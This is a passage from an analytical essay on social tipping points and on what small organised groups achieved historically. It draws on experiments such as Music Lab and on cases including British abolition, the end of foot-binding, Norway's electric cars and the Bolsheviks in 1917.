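Nobody can normally release a song again from the same starting point to check whether it would still become a hit. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website, Music Lab, to do this. The 14,341 participants, most of them recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were divided at random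 among eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads.

Salganik and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment. In one, the songs appeared in random order. In the other, people who could see the counts found the most popular songs at the top of the list, which made popularity harder to ignore.

To measure how unpredictable a song's success was, the researchers compared its share of downloads, m, in every pair of worlds:

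u = average of |m(j) − m(k)| over all 28 pairs of worlds j and k

For example, if a song gets 8% of the downloads in one world and 2% in another, that pair of worlds contributes a difference of six percentage points.

When people could see the counts, popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less so. Popularity also became harder to predict, since the same song could do well in one world and badly in another. Both effects were stronger when the list put the most popular songs first.

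Quality still affected how well a song did. Salganik and colleagues measured it by how often people downloaded a song when they couldn't see the download counts. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Knowing more about the songs or the listeners would not have removed this uncertainty, because listeners were assigned to worlds at random.

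The experiment shows that feedback can make an outcome unpredictable even for someone who knows what everyone likes. A group with a popular cause can probably avoid the worst results, but it can't count on winning. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets, where advertising, reviews and media attention add to it. The experiment doesn't show a tipping point, since nobody measured a threshold that a song had to pass.

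### When randomness makes a crowd more predictable

Granovetter's crowd is unpredictable because one missing person can stop a cascade. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, noticed that this depends on people following their thresholds exactly. Real people sometimes act on impulse or hang back when they would normally join. In their version, a person's chance of taking part in the next round is

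p = 1 / (1 + e^(0.2(T − L)))

Here T is the person's threshold and L is the share of the group currently taking part, both in percent. Someone whose threshold equals the current share has a 50% chance of taking part. The chance falls to 12% if the threshold is 10 points above that share, and to below 1% if it is 25 points above.

Macy and Evtushenko found in simulations that randomness in individual decisions can make a group's behavior easier to predict. They simulated groups of 100 people with an average threshold of 25% and a standard deviation of 12.2 points, a mix that Granovetter had found especially hard to predict. When people followed their thresholds exactly, a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the others failed. When their decisions were partly random, practically all the groups reached full participation within about 25 rounds. Groups of 1,000 took about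 ten rounds, while groups of ten remained unpredictable.

A cascade stalls when nobody is quite willing to take the next step. In a large crowd, somebody will probably take it by chance, and the others can then follow. This randomness can even start a cascade when nobody's threshold is low enough to go first. Macy and Evtushenko call this "spontaneous instigation" and suggest it may help explain surprises such as the Arab Spring.

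They advise leaders of large groups to build enthusiasm and be patient, and leaders of small groups to make sure the boldest members turn up. A few activists in a large population may not need to find the one person with a threshold of 1, but if a crowd that is ready to act will produce its own instigator, the activists may affect only when it acts.

The model is also less useful under a dictatorship. A forecaster would need to know the average threshold, but people have good reason to hide their own. In the model, people who join too early can drop out in the next round, but a real protester might be in prison by then.

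### Early-warning signals

Even if nobody can observe thresholds, a population might behave differently when it is close to tipping. Ecologists and climate scientists look for "critical slowing down", in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches a tipping point.

Suppose a jump in petrol prices raises electric cars' share of sales by 10 percentage points, and a fraction r of any such increase remains a month later. After three months, about one point is left if r is 0.5, and about seven points are left if r is 0.9. If r reaches 1, the share never returns to its old level.

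Slow recovery also allows disturbances to pile up. If random shocks with variance s² arrive every month, the variance of sales, V, settles where

V = r²V + s²

which gives

V = s² / (1 − r²)

The variance is 1.3s² when r is 0.5 and 5.3s² when r is 0.9. So as a tipping point approaches, sales should swing more widely, and each month should resemble the previous one more closely. Analysts can look for both changes without knowing where the threshold is.

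Researchers have detected early warning signals before lakes collapsed and forests died back. Some of the best evidence for societies comes from car markets. *Positive tipping points* (Alkemade, Constantino and colleagues, 2025), a section of the Global Tipping Points Report 2025, cites research on China and Europe, where, from 2020, the market share of petrol and diesel cars recovered more slowly from disturbances and then dropped abruptly. In Britain, spikes in electric cars' share of views of online adverts for second-hand vehicles have become larger and longer-lasting.

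These results are promising, but they don't yet show that tipping points can be foreseen. Researchers found the Chinese and European signals after the markets had changed, and the pandemic was also disrupting car sales in 2020. A better test would be to publish forecasts for many markets and count the false alarms. Alkemade and colleagues accept that slow recovery doesn't guarantee tipping, and they call for better indicators.

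Opinions are harder to monitor than car sales. Smith, Folke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Criticality and critical agency in societal tipping processes towards sustainability* that past surveys and election results aren't detailed enough for these methods, which are also unreliable for systems that never settle into an equilibrium. Abrams and colleagues add that some tipping happens without critical slowing down, because a random shock can push a system past its tipping point or conditions can change too fast for it to adapt.

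Kuran's ten-person society would probably give no warning of this kind, because public opposition stays at 10% until an official humiliates someone whose protest then sets off the others. No one seems to have used an early-warning signal to publicly forecast a revolution or a change in a social norm that then happened.

### Changing what people think others think

A group that can't locate a threshold may still lower it by correcting people's beliefs about each other. The San Diego poll did this in a laboratory. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) tried it in Saudi Arabia, where a woman needed the approval of a male guardian, usually her husband or father, before taking a job. J-PAL's *The Effects of Misperceptions of Social Norms on Female Labor Force Participation* reports that fewer than 15% of Saudi women over 15 were in the labour market in 2017,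 and that the experiment involved 500 married men.

The vast majority of these men privately supported women working outside the home, but they substantially underestimated how many similar men agreed. The researchers corrected this belief for a randomly chosen part of the group. As already mentioned, this raised the share of men who signed their wives up for a job-matching service by nine percentage points, even though signing up cost them something.

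Bursztyn and colleagues reported in a 2018 version of the paper that, four months later, the informed men's wives had applied for outside work and gone to job interviews more often than the other men's wives. When the researchers ran another experiment with a local company, telling women about the real level of support affected which job they chose.

A later survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely confirmed that both men and women underestimated support for women working. But the students' answers about how women's work affects the family followed markedly different patterns. So even if a campaign corrects a mistaken belief about women's jobs, there may be no similar mistake to correct about childcare.

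The Saudi experiment is good evidence that a few people with a survey can change consequential behaviour. It measured the effect only on the men who received the information and on their wives, so it doesn't show whether the change spread to other households, as tipping would require. The method also depends on actual opinion favouring the change. If most of the men had opposed women working, an honest report of their views might have strengthened the norm against it.

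A less honest group could fake the support. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up to Music Lab with 12,207 participants, reversed the songs' displayed popularity, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal didn't hold for the market as a whole. This partial success required control of the website's counts, which a group promoting its favourite song wouldn't normally have.

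### The search for climate tipping points

Climate researchers have made some of the most ambitious attempts to plan social tipping. James Hansen made an early proposal when he argued to a state regulator against a new coal plant in Iowa. According to Kopp and colleagues, he thought blocking this one plant might be a social tipping point that led to a change in policy.

In 2020 the social scientist Ilona Otto and colleagues published a broader plan, based on expert views and a review of earlier research. They identified six parts of society that might tip towards rapid cuts in emissions. The table follows the summary by Eker, Wilson and colleagues (2023) in *A dynamic systems approach to harness the potential of social tipping*.

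| Part of society | Proposed way to start the change |
|---|---|
| Energy production and storage | Subsidise clean energy and decentralise production |
| Financial markets | Sell fossil-fuel assets so that other investors see them as risky |
| Education | Teach climate change in schools |
| Norms and values | Have a few thought leaders speak out against fossil fuels |
| Cities | Choose clean technologies, which lowers costs and attracts consumers |
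| Consumer information | Disclose the emissions caused by each product |

A small group without official power could try the campaign on norms, and perhaps persuade some investors to sell. Most of the other proposals need a government, a city authority or a large company to carry them out, so the group would have to win over an institution first.

The economist Doyne Farmer and colleagues had proposed a similar idea in 2019, that of looking for "sensitive intervention points", where a small action could cause a large change that reinforces itself. A "kick" pushes a system onto a new path without changing its rules, as when ten office workers all start offering fist bumps on the same Monday. A "shift" changes the rules, as when a manager bans handshakes. A kick works only if the office is already near its threshold, whereas a shift can move the threshold.

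Alkemade and colleagues turn these ideas into a procedure for identifying and triggering tipping points. A planner defines a system, such as the British car market, and checks whether a similar system has tipped elsewhere or whether feedbacks in this one could become strong enough to tip it. The planner then estimates how far adoption has progressed and decides which actions to take, and in what order.

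Alkemade and colleagues see particular promise in products that factories can make in large numbers, such as solar panels and batteries. The cost of such a product tends to fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, a pattern known as Wright's law. Suppose that a clean product costs twice as much as its dirty rival and that each doubling cuts its cost by 20%. It matches the rival's price after n doublings, where

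0.8ⁿ = 0.5

so n is about 3.1, and total production must grow almost ninefold. This is only a rough forecast, because the rival's price can also change and the rate of learning may slow down. But prices and production are public, while private opinions are not, so a tipping point in price should be easier to foresee than one in politics.

The report concludes that solar and wind power have passed tipping points worldwide, and that electric cars, battery storage and heat pumps have done so in leading markets. Solar capacity has been doubling every three years, although China installed 65% of the new capacity in 2024. The case for tipping is therefore strongest where falling costs drive much of the change, and a group can learn little from it about how to change a moral norm.

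The wider evidence is thin. Eker and colleagues reviewed 36 articles on social tipping and found that most relied on theory and narrative, and covered only one system and only the feedbacks that would help the desired change. Opposing feedbacks can be just as important. For example, rapid sales of fossil-fuel assets could destabilise the financial system, and a moral campaign against fossil fuels could polarise the public and provoke the industry. Protesters have stopped or delayed many energy projects, including low-carbon ones, but activists were assassinated in 10% of 649 cases.

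### Electric cars in Norway

Norway is probably the best national example of deliberate tipping. Alkemade and colleagues place the tipping point of its car market around 2012, when only about 3% of new cars were fully electric. By 2024 the figure was almost 90%. The electric share of all cars on the road rises more slowly, since people keep their cars for years.

The Norwegian government made electric cars cheaper to buy, largely by exempting them from taxes, and let them use bus lanes. Several feedbacks then helped adoption grow. More electric cars made it worthwhile to build more charging stations, which made the cars more convenient to own. People also saw their neighbours driving them, and owners and companies gained an interest in defending the policies.

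Another feedback came mostly from abroad, as batteries became better and cheaper the more of them manufacturers around the world produced. Norway's policies could make the tipping point come sooner, but they would have achieved much less if batteries had stayed as they were in 1990. Norway also has no car makers of its own, which may have reduced opposition.

A few campaigners played a part in Norway's shift to electric cars. Around 1990, members of the pop group a-ha and the environmental organisation Bellona drove a converted electric Fiat through road tolls without paying, until the authorities seized it. Norway exempted electric cars from import tax in 1990 and from road tolls in 1997. The exemptions cost the state little when hardly anyone owned an electric car. They were already in place when better models arrived.

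It is hard to say how much credit the campaigners deserve. They may have helped to win rules that were later important in tipping the market, which would be impressive leverage for a handful of people. But politicians had to pass those rules and keep them for decades, taxpayers had to bear the growing cost, and foreign companies had to build cars that ordinary families wanted.

The Norwegian case also shows why the 25% figure from the naming experiment is a poor guide to other kinds of change. The market apparently tipped when electric cars were a tiny share of sales, because price and convenience were bigger obstacles than a lack of committed supporters. It is less certain that the change would last without further help, because the state still taxes petrol cars more heavily than electric ones, and current sales figures can't show what buyers would do if it stopped.

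Alkemade and colleagues compare the British market in 2025 with Norway's in about 2015. If Britain follows the same path, planners will have more reason to think they can foresee tipping points by looking at similar places. But Britain, unlike Norway, has car manufacturers and doesn't get almost all its electricity from hydropower.

### Is the idea overused?

Manjana Milkoreit, who led the 2018 review of definitions, criticised the overuse of the concept in *Social tipping points everywhere?* (2023). Eker and colleagues cite that article when they note that researchers now tend to treat social tipping points as desirable and intentional, in addition to the four usual characteristics, which makes the hoped-for outcome part of the definition. Smith and colleagues, who include Milkoreit, cite it when they warn that assuming anyone can steer an intervention towards the result they want is risky.

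Kopp and colleagues object that the idea makes social change look too simple. Changes that appear sudden often have roots going back decades, which people overlook when they credit the final event. Nobody can tell whether a change is irreversible until much later. Whether a tipping point is "positive" also depends on who is speaking. In December 2023 the head of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, warned that pressure against fossil fuels might reach a tipping point with irreversible consequences, an outcome many climate activists would have welcomed.

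Their criticism extends to the climate. In some climate models, a major system of Atlantic currents collapses in one run and persists in another, even with identical emissions, so, as with the songs in Music Lab, the outcome doesn't become certain at any exact point. Kopp and colleagues suggest that researchers who study social change might do better to talk about "leverage points", a term that doesn't imply a threshold.

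Abrams, Milkoreit and colleagues defend the concept of tipping points in their 2026 synthesis. They agree that a single fixed number is misleading, because a threshold depends on several conditions. They also propose a spectrum on which a system can have strong feedbacks but only a weak threshold. Social thresholds tend to be the weakest, because people can see a change coming and act to help or prevent it. They argue that uncertainty about the threshold doesn't justify inaction, and that the conditions affecting it give planners several ways to intervene.

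This answers the charge of false precision well, but it makes claims about tipping harder to test. If a campaign fails, its supporters can always say that one of the other conditions was wrong. Abrams and colleagues are also inconsistent about what counts as a threshold. They exclude smartphones for lacking a sharp threshold, but for electric cars they list an S-shaped adoption curve as the evidence of threshold behaviour. Ordinary contagion also produces an S-shaped curve.

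Smith and colleagues propose studying "criticality" and "critical agency" instead of looking for a tipping point. Criticality is how likely a society is to tip under current conditions, and critical agency is people's ability to raise or lower that likelihood. Activists might weaken support for the old system, develop an alternative and build networks before any opportunity arises. A financial crisis or an extreme flood might then start the change, or the activists might start it themselves.

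The proposal fits the evidence on unpredictability better than a search for a single threshold does. It also gives a small group something useful to do while it waits. But nobody yet has a reliable way to measure the criticality of a real society, so the proposal is mainly a plan for research. Smith and colleagues also warn that a society near a tipping point can change in several directions, some of them violent, and that people with different aims may undo each other's work.

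### Which cases were exploitable?

None of these cases clearly meets all four conditions for an exploitable tipping point.

| Case | Did a tipping point exist? | Could anyone locate it in advance? | Could a small group reach it? | Did the change go as intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music Lab | Not shown | No | Only with control of the download counts | With false counts, for most songs but not the whole market |
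| Saudi men's beliefs | Not shown | No, though a survey found hidden support | Unknown, though the information was cheap to provide | Yes, among participants |
| Norway's electric cars | Probably | Researchers dated it afterwards | Only with the government's help | Largely, for new cars |
| Otto and colleagues' proposals | Plausible for energy, uncertain elsewhere | Perhaps where price is the main obstacle | Rarely without official power | Mostly untested |

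Norway's experience suggests that a small group might have its best chance if it finds a useful product that is becoming cheaper and asks the government for exemptions while few people would use them. The exemptions would cost the state little at first, and the group could follow the price gap in public data. It would still need officials willing to agree and manufacturers elsewhere who kept improving the product.

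## What did small organised groups achieve in history?

Small groups are often good at winning favours such as Norway's tax exemptions for electric cars. Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

### Why small groups organise more easily

Suppose that a tariff on imported steel would bring five steel companies £2 million a year each and cost ten million households £1 a year each. Lobbying for it costs £500,000. Any one of the companies would profit even if it paid the whole bill. A household that spent £5 fighting the tariff would still have lost money after a year if it won, and it would get the cheaper steel anyway if other households defeated the tariff. So the companies hire a lobbyist and the households don't, although there are two million households for every company.

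Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson thought they did so mainly by compelling people to join or by offering members something besides political success, with lobbying as a by-product. American farm organisations, for example, sold insurance, and veterans' organisations ran social clubs.

Olson's theory explains less well why people campaign on behalf of others. He wrote that it was "not at all sufficient" for philanthropic and religious lobbies. It therefore better explains why merchants defended the slave trade than why other people set out to abolish it.

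The sociologists Oliver and Marwell, in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), argued that the effect of size depends on costs. If a benefit costs more to provide when more people share it, large groups are at a disadvantage, as Olson said. But a campaign for a new law costs about the same whether the law helps a thousand people or a million, and a large group is more likely to include someone willing to pay for it. If one person in 100 would pay the whole cost, the chance that a group of n people contains at least one of them is

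1 − 0.99ⁿ

This is about 10% for a group of ten, 63% for a group of 100 and almost 100% for a group of 1,000.

A larger group may need fewer contributors. In one of Oliver and Marwell's examples, computer users want to buy a $125 program, and the average user will give $5. If everyone gives exactly $5, it takes 25 people to buy it. If some are more generous, the top 20 givers in a group of 100 can cover the cost, while in a group of 10,000 the top 16 can.

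*A Theory of the Critical Mass. I* (Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira, 1985) calls these few big contributors the "critical mass", a different meaning from the share of a population that can tip the rest. What the contributors can achieve depends on how much the first efforts accomplish. Sometimes a few people can do the whole job, as when a small legal team and a few willing plaintiffs won the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools. At other times early efforts achieve almost nothing by themselves, and a few people must contribute through this early stage before joining is worthwhile for anyone else.

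One person with a lot at stake can be enough to secure a benefit for a whole group. Oliver and colleagues imagine a neighbourhood of 1,000 homes that would each lose $20,000 in value if the local school closed. A lawyer could save the school for $100,000. No ordinary homeowner would pay that alone, but a developer with 50 unsold houses there would lose $1 million if the school closed, so would gain by paying the entire fee.

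### The campaign against the British slave trade

In 1787 a committee of 12 men in London set out to end Britain's trade in enslaved Africans. Nine were Quakers, a religious minority who could not sit in Parliament. According to Harmer's chronology of the campaign, the committee's chairman, Granville Sharp, wanted to oppose slavery itself, but the other founders chose to attack only the trade.

An earlier petition, signed by about 300 Quakers, had made no real impact because, according to Quakers in the World's *Anti-Slavery in Britain*, Quakers were too far outside the mainstream to be influential. The new committee gained access to Parliament by bringing in Anglicans, among them Sharp and the campaigner Thomas Clarkson. William Wilberforce, an evangelical Anglican MP, became its spokesman there.

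The Quakers brought money, business skills and an organisation. In the 1780s they numbered 50,000 and had a network of 150 correspondents around the country, according to Quakers in the World's *Quaker organisation and Anti-Slavery campaigning*. Clarkson considered this network a key reason for taking on the task. The committee was tiny, but it started with national connections that most small groups would need years to build.

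Clarkson rode 35,000 miles on horseback to collect evidence about the slave trade. The pottery manufacturer Josiah Wedgwood designed a seal showing a kneeling man in chains, with the motto "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?" Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano, who had both been enslaved, wrote and campaigned against the trade. Local supporters organised about 100 petitions in 1788 and 519 in 1792. The 1792 petitions had some 390,000 names, or about 4% of the population. Many people also stopped buying sugar grown by slaves.

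The planters and merchants who profited from the slave trade replied with petitions and leaflets. They were the kind of concentrated interest that Olson described, and they kept the trade legal for 20 years. In 1792 the House of Commons voted to end it gradually, but the House of Lords delayed. War with revolutionary France and a slave uprising in what is now Haiti then made reform look dangerous, and the campaign almost stopped.

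Parliamentary tactics revived the campaign against the slave trade. In 1806 the lawyer James Stephen helped draft a bill that stopped British traders from supplying slaves to foreign colonies. The abolitionists presented it as a wartime measure against Britain's enemies and said little about slavery. The bill passed and ended a large part of the trade. A new government that favoured abolition had also just taken office. In 1807 the Commons voted by 283 to 16 to abolish the rest of the trade.

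Economic decline is the best-known rival explanation. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery as its Caribbean colonies became less valuable to its industrial economy. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies were still valuable and growing when Parliament abolished the slave trade. His argument seriously weakens the claim that Britain abolished the trade because it was no longer profitable, although industrial growth may still have made abolition easier to afford.

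Brown (2006), in *Moral Capital*, also rejects economic determinism, and traces the abolitionist movement to the American Revolution. The quarrel with the colonists over liberty drew attention to slavery, and the crisis made many people in Britain anxious about the character of their empire. Opposing the slave trade became politically useful and morally prestigious. According to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023), almost all scholarship on abolitionism now at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. That does not settle whether slavery would eventually have ended without the campaign.

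If Brown is right, the committee deserves much of the credit for turning a widespread feeling into a law, but it was also lucky in its timing, and the same 12 men might have achieved very little 20 years earlier. Petitioning spread from town to town much like a cascade, yet the trade did not end when more than 4% of the population signed in 1792. Parliament made the change, so this is mainly a case of institutional influence with a large public movement behind it.

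### The end of foot-binding in China

The end of foot-binding looks more like tipping, because millions of families had to change what they did at home. For centuries, mothers in much of China bound their daughters' feet from about the age of six, bending the toes under the sole until the foot was permanently deformed. It was extremely painful, and some girls died. Imperial orders against it in the 17th and 19th centuries failed.

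Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, explains footbinding as a convention of the marriage market. Parents bound their daughters' feet because they believed that no respectable family would accept a bride with unbound feet. Even a family that disliked the practice couldn't safely stop alone.

Missionaries founded the first society against foot-binding in 1874. They borrowed the public pledge from the American campaign against alcohol. Members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. A Chinese society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. The campaigners also told people that the rest of the world did not bind women's feet, and explained the advantages of natural feet.

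A simple model shows why the pledge could work. Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015), in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, wrote it down for a different practice, but the structure is the same. Suppose that families meet at random to arrange marriages, and that a match succeeds only if both follow the practice or both reject it. A successful marriage is worth b, and the practice costs c in pain, illness and risk. If a share q of families follow the practice, following it is worth qb − c on average and rejecting it is worth (1 − q)b. Rejecting it becomes the better choice once the share who reject it passes

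(b − c)/(2b)

The tipping point is 30% if the cost is 40% of the value of a marriage, and almost 50% if the cost is close to zero.

The pledge allowed a much smaller group to begin. Because it covered sons as well as daughters, members could marry each other's children and no longer depended on everyone else. Mackie points out that a large enough group of families would be better off giving up the practice together, even with fewer partners to choose from. Each new member then widened the other members' choice of partners, which gave them a reason to recruit. Meanwhile, publicity about the harm lowered the tipping point.

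The speed of the change fits this account. Mackie cites a survey of Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, where 99% of women had bound feet in 1889, 94% in 1899 and none by 1919. The 300,000 members were less than 0.1% of China's population, but marriage markets were local, so they could have been a large share of the families in some places. Mackie did not measure these local shares.

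Bossen and Gates (2017), in *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, offer a very different explanation based on interviews with about 1,800 elderly women in Chinese villages. In their view, footbinding was a way to make young girls sit still and work with their hands, spinning thread and weaving cloth, some of it for sale. Factory-made thread and cloth then became so cheap that this work lost its value, and families no longer had a reason to bind. One woman recalled that her mother bound her feet in a field, made her walk home and then sat her down to spin.

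In *Economic correlates of footbinding* (2018), Melissa Brown and Damian Satterthwaite-Phillips tested the idea on a larger set of interviews, with more than 7,600 women from 12 inland provinces. Girls who did handwork for sale or wages were 1.24 times as likely as other girls to have had their feet bound, after allowing for wealth, birth year, education and other differences. In Sichuan they were only 1.05 times as likely. Whether a girl had heard about the government's ban on foot-binding made no difference, which weakens the case that the ban ended the practice. Earlier work on the same women had found that bound feet did not help most of them to marry, or to marry into a richer family.

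The economic account has weaknesses too. *How moral progress happens* (Hadshar, 2022) notes that Bossen and Gates did not control for other differences between families, and that a ratio of 1.05 is very small. If binding kept girls at their work, bound girls should also have spun more each day, but they didn't. This last objection is weaker than it seems, because the comparison covered only girls who spun, so it can't show whether binding led more girls to become spinners.

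The two explanations may apply to different places. The interviews come from remote villages, where most girls' families had little contact with the campaign. The pledge societies worked mainly in cities, where families seem to have stopped binding feet in the 1900s and 1910s, a decade or two before most villages. But factories were also appearing in the coastal cities then, so the decline there can't all be credited to the campaign. Hadshar concludes that the campaign brought the urban decline forward by years or possibly decades, but that economic change would have ended the practice anyway, which seems a fair reading of patchy evidence.

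### A test of the pledge in Sudan

Mackie considered female genital cutting in Africa a similar marriage convention and predicted that pledges would help to end it too. In 1998 he learned that villages in Senegal had invented the pledge independently and that it was spreading to their neighbours. Development agencies later spent millions of dollars a year on programmes that gather families to publicly renounce cutting.

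Efferson and colleagues tested the theory behind these programmes in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. If cutting is a convention that families must share to marry, nearly every family in a community should cut or nearly none should. Parents might not answer honestly, so the researchers looked for henna on the feet of about 2,300 girls starting school. Families there put henna on a young girl's feet only when she is cut, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. Doctors also asked the girls about cutting during a routine medical examination.

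One community had a cutting rate of 100%. Rates in the others were spread between the extremes, with no gap between communities that cut and communities that didn't. Families who cut their daughters often lived next door to families who did not. A separate test of 2,260 adults' automatic associations with cut and uncut girls found a single broad spread of attitudes rather than the two clusters that two opposing norms should have produced.

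Efferson and colleagues stress that marriage prospects may still matter to some families, and in every community some people said they would refuse a match over cutting. The results count against the simple view that a whole community is trapped in a practice everyone would give up together. They are compatible with a threshold model in which people differ widely, since participation can then settle at a middle level. But in such a community, a public pledge may lead no one else to stop. Vogt told the University of Zurich that a declaration might only bring together families already inclined to stop.

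Evidence from Sudan in 2013 can't establish what happened in China a century earlier, and Tinghsien's fall from 99% to zero fits the marriage model's predictions much better than anything in Gezira does. The comparison is more useful as a warning to organisers, who could check whether a practice is nearly universal before planning a campaign that depends on tipping it.

### The Mont Pelerin Society and the turn to markets

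In April 1947 the economist Friedrich Hayek brought 39 people to a hotel near Mont Pèlerin in Switzerland. Most were economists, historians and philosophers who feared that central planning was destroying freedom. They formed a society that met regularly, debated in private and took no official positions. Three decades later, governments in Britain, the United States and elsewhere began adopting policies that the society's members had long recommended, such as strict control of the money supply, lower taxes and less regulation.

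In *The Intellectuals and Socialism* (1949), Hayek argued that socialists had succeeded by persuading teachers, journalists and other people who pass ideas on, and that their opponents should do the same. When the British businessman Antony Fisher asked him whether to go into politics, Hayek advised him to support research instead. Fisher made a fortune from chicken farming and in 1955 founded the Institute of Economic Affairs, a think tank that published readable pamphlets for students, journalists and politicians. He later helped start similar institutes in other countries.

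These ideas had little effect on policy while the post-war economy was growing well. In the 1970s, prices and unemployment rose together, which standard economic policies could not easily explain or cure. British inflation reached about 24% in 1975. Milton Friedman, who had attended the first meeting, had warned in 1967 that governments could not keep unemployment down for long by accepting higher inflation. He later wrote that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people do then depends on the ideas that are lying around.

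The main rival explanation is that the crisis itself caused the policy changes. Some governments changed course without any obvious help from the society's friends. Britain's Labour government adopted targets for the money supply and cut spending in 1976, three years before Margaret Thatcher became prime minister. In the United States, President Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, deregulated the airlines and appointed the central banker who brought inflation down. New Zealand's market reforms began under a Labour government in 1984. Perhaps any government facing the same inflation would have adopted similar policies.

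But a crisis does not determine the remedy. The depression of the 1930s had led many countries towards more state control. In Britain in 1976, left-wing ministers proposed import controls and more planning, which the cabinet considered and rejected. The political scientist Peter Hall argues in *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (1993) that politicians, financial journalists and outside institutes led Britain's move to the new economics, while most Treasury officials did not. This suggests that Hayek's allies had chosen the right people to persuade.

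The society probably affected which policies were available and respectable when the old ones failed. Its influence was institutional, and because it had little control over when those policies failed, it had to wait a long time for a lucky opportunity. It also depended on elected politicians, business donors and ordinary voters. Changing economic policy took a parliamentary majority, and there is no sign of a threshold of public support beyond which the change became self-sustaining.

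### The Bolsheviks in 1917

The Bolsheviks are the usual example of a tiny party that seized a huge country. In February 1917 they had about 24,000 members, or roughly one in 7,000 people in an empire of more than 160 million, and by the end of October they ruled the capital.

They did not start the revolution that made this possible. In late February, women textile workers in Petrograd, now St Petersburg, went on strike and marched for bread. Other workers joined them, and within a few days soldiers who had orders to shoot were changing sides. The tsar gave up the throne a week after the first march. This was much more like a cascade than what followed in October, and it surprised even professional revolutionaries. Vladimir Lenin, the Bolshevik leader, had told an audience in Zurich in January that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles.

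The Provisional Government that took over continued the war against Germany and postponed land reform. The Bolsheviks promised peace, land and bread, and by late summer they had more than 200,000 members. In August the army's commander, General Kornilov, appeared to be attempting a coup. The government accepted the Bolsheviks' help against him, and many of their supporters kept the weapons they received. In September the party won a majority in the Petrograd Soviet, an elected council of workers and soldiers. The city's troops were more willing to obey the Soviet than to obey the government.

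The Soviet's Bolshevik-led military committee then took control of the garrison. On 24 and 25 October its forces occupied bridges, railway stations, the telephone exchange and the state bank. Very few soldiers would defend the government. In *A People's Tragedy* (1996), the historian Orlando Figes reports Leon Trotsky's estimate that at most 25,000 to 30,000 people took an active part, about 5% of the workers and soldiers in the city.

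Historians disagree about how much of this the party's organisation explains. Richard Pipes, in *The Russian Revolution* (1990), describes October as a coup by a small conspiracy. Alexander Rabinowitch, in *The Bolsheviks Come to Power* (1976), gives more weight to the popularity of the party's programme and to how open and argumentative the party was in 1917, when local branches often ignored the leadership.

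Elections held a few weeks later support parts of both accounts. The Bolsheviks won about a quarter of the vote, well behind the Socialist Revolutionaries, who had most of the peasants' support. But they won nearly half the votes in Petrograd and did very well among soldiers stationed nearby. They were a minority in Russia as a whole but had mass support in the places that mattered for taking power. They closed the new parliament after one day and fought a civil war that lasted for years, which would hardly have been necessary if the population had tipped in their favour.

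Luck played a large part in the Bolsheviks' success. The German government let Lenin cross Germany to get home, hoping he would weaken Russia's war effort. On the night of the uprising, according to Figes, a patrol stopped him on his way to party headquarters and let him go because he looked like a harmless drunk. Above all, the army and the state were already falling apart. A party of 24,000 that tried the same thing against a government with loyal troops would probably have ended up in prison, as many Bolsheviks had before 1917.

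### Counting the groups that failed

Anyone who looks for small groups that changed history will find some. If 1,000 groups each have a 1% chance of success, about ten will succeed. Their founders will have stories about patience, planning and commitment, but many of the 990 groups that failed may have been just as patient.

The sociologist William Gamson tried to avoid this problem in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). He sampled 53 American groups that had challenged those in power between 1800 and 1945, including failures and groups few people now remember. Twenty-six of them, or 49%, won at least some of the benefits they wanted. Twenty-two won neither benefits nor recognition from their opponents.

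This success rate is surprisingly high, but it varied with the group's aim. Only one of the 16 groups that wanted to remove or replace their opponents won new benefits, compared with 25 of the 37 groups with more limited aims. The London committee's decision to attack the slave trade first and leave slavery itself for later therefore looks sensible, and the Bolsheviks look like a rare exception. The sample can't include groups that left no trace in the historical record, so the true failure rate must be higher.

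Gamson also found that centralised groups with clear internal rules did better, especially if they avoided splits. In *The Weakness of Organization* (1980), Jack Goldstone reanalysed the data and found that organisation and tactics made little difference once he set aside the groups that wanted to replace their opponents. Most of the remaining groups eventually won something, and they tended to win during national crises such as wars and depressions. With only 53 groups in the data, neither analysis can be decisive. But Goldstone's result fits the four cases, since an imperial defeat, foreign competition, inflation and a world war each brought about changes that the organisers could not have made themselves.

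### Backlash and radical allies

A group can also set back its own cause. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow examined Black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972. Counties close to nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats by about 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points in presidential elections. Violent protests had the opposite effect. Rainfall keeps people off the streets for reasons unrelated to politics, so Wasow used it to study how the violence of April 1968 affected that year's election. He estimated that the violence moved white voters towards the Republicans by between 1.5 and 7.9 points, probably enough to decide the result.

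Gamson's data seem to suggest otherwise, since six of the eight groups that used violence won new benefits. But he thought these groups mostly turned to violence because they were already confident of winning. His sample also includes many strikes and local conflicts, where a group could pressure an employer without needing voters' goodwill.

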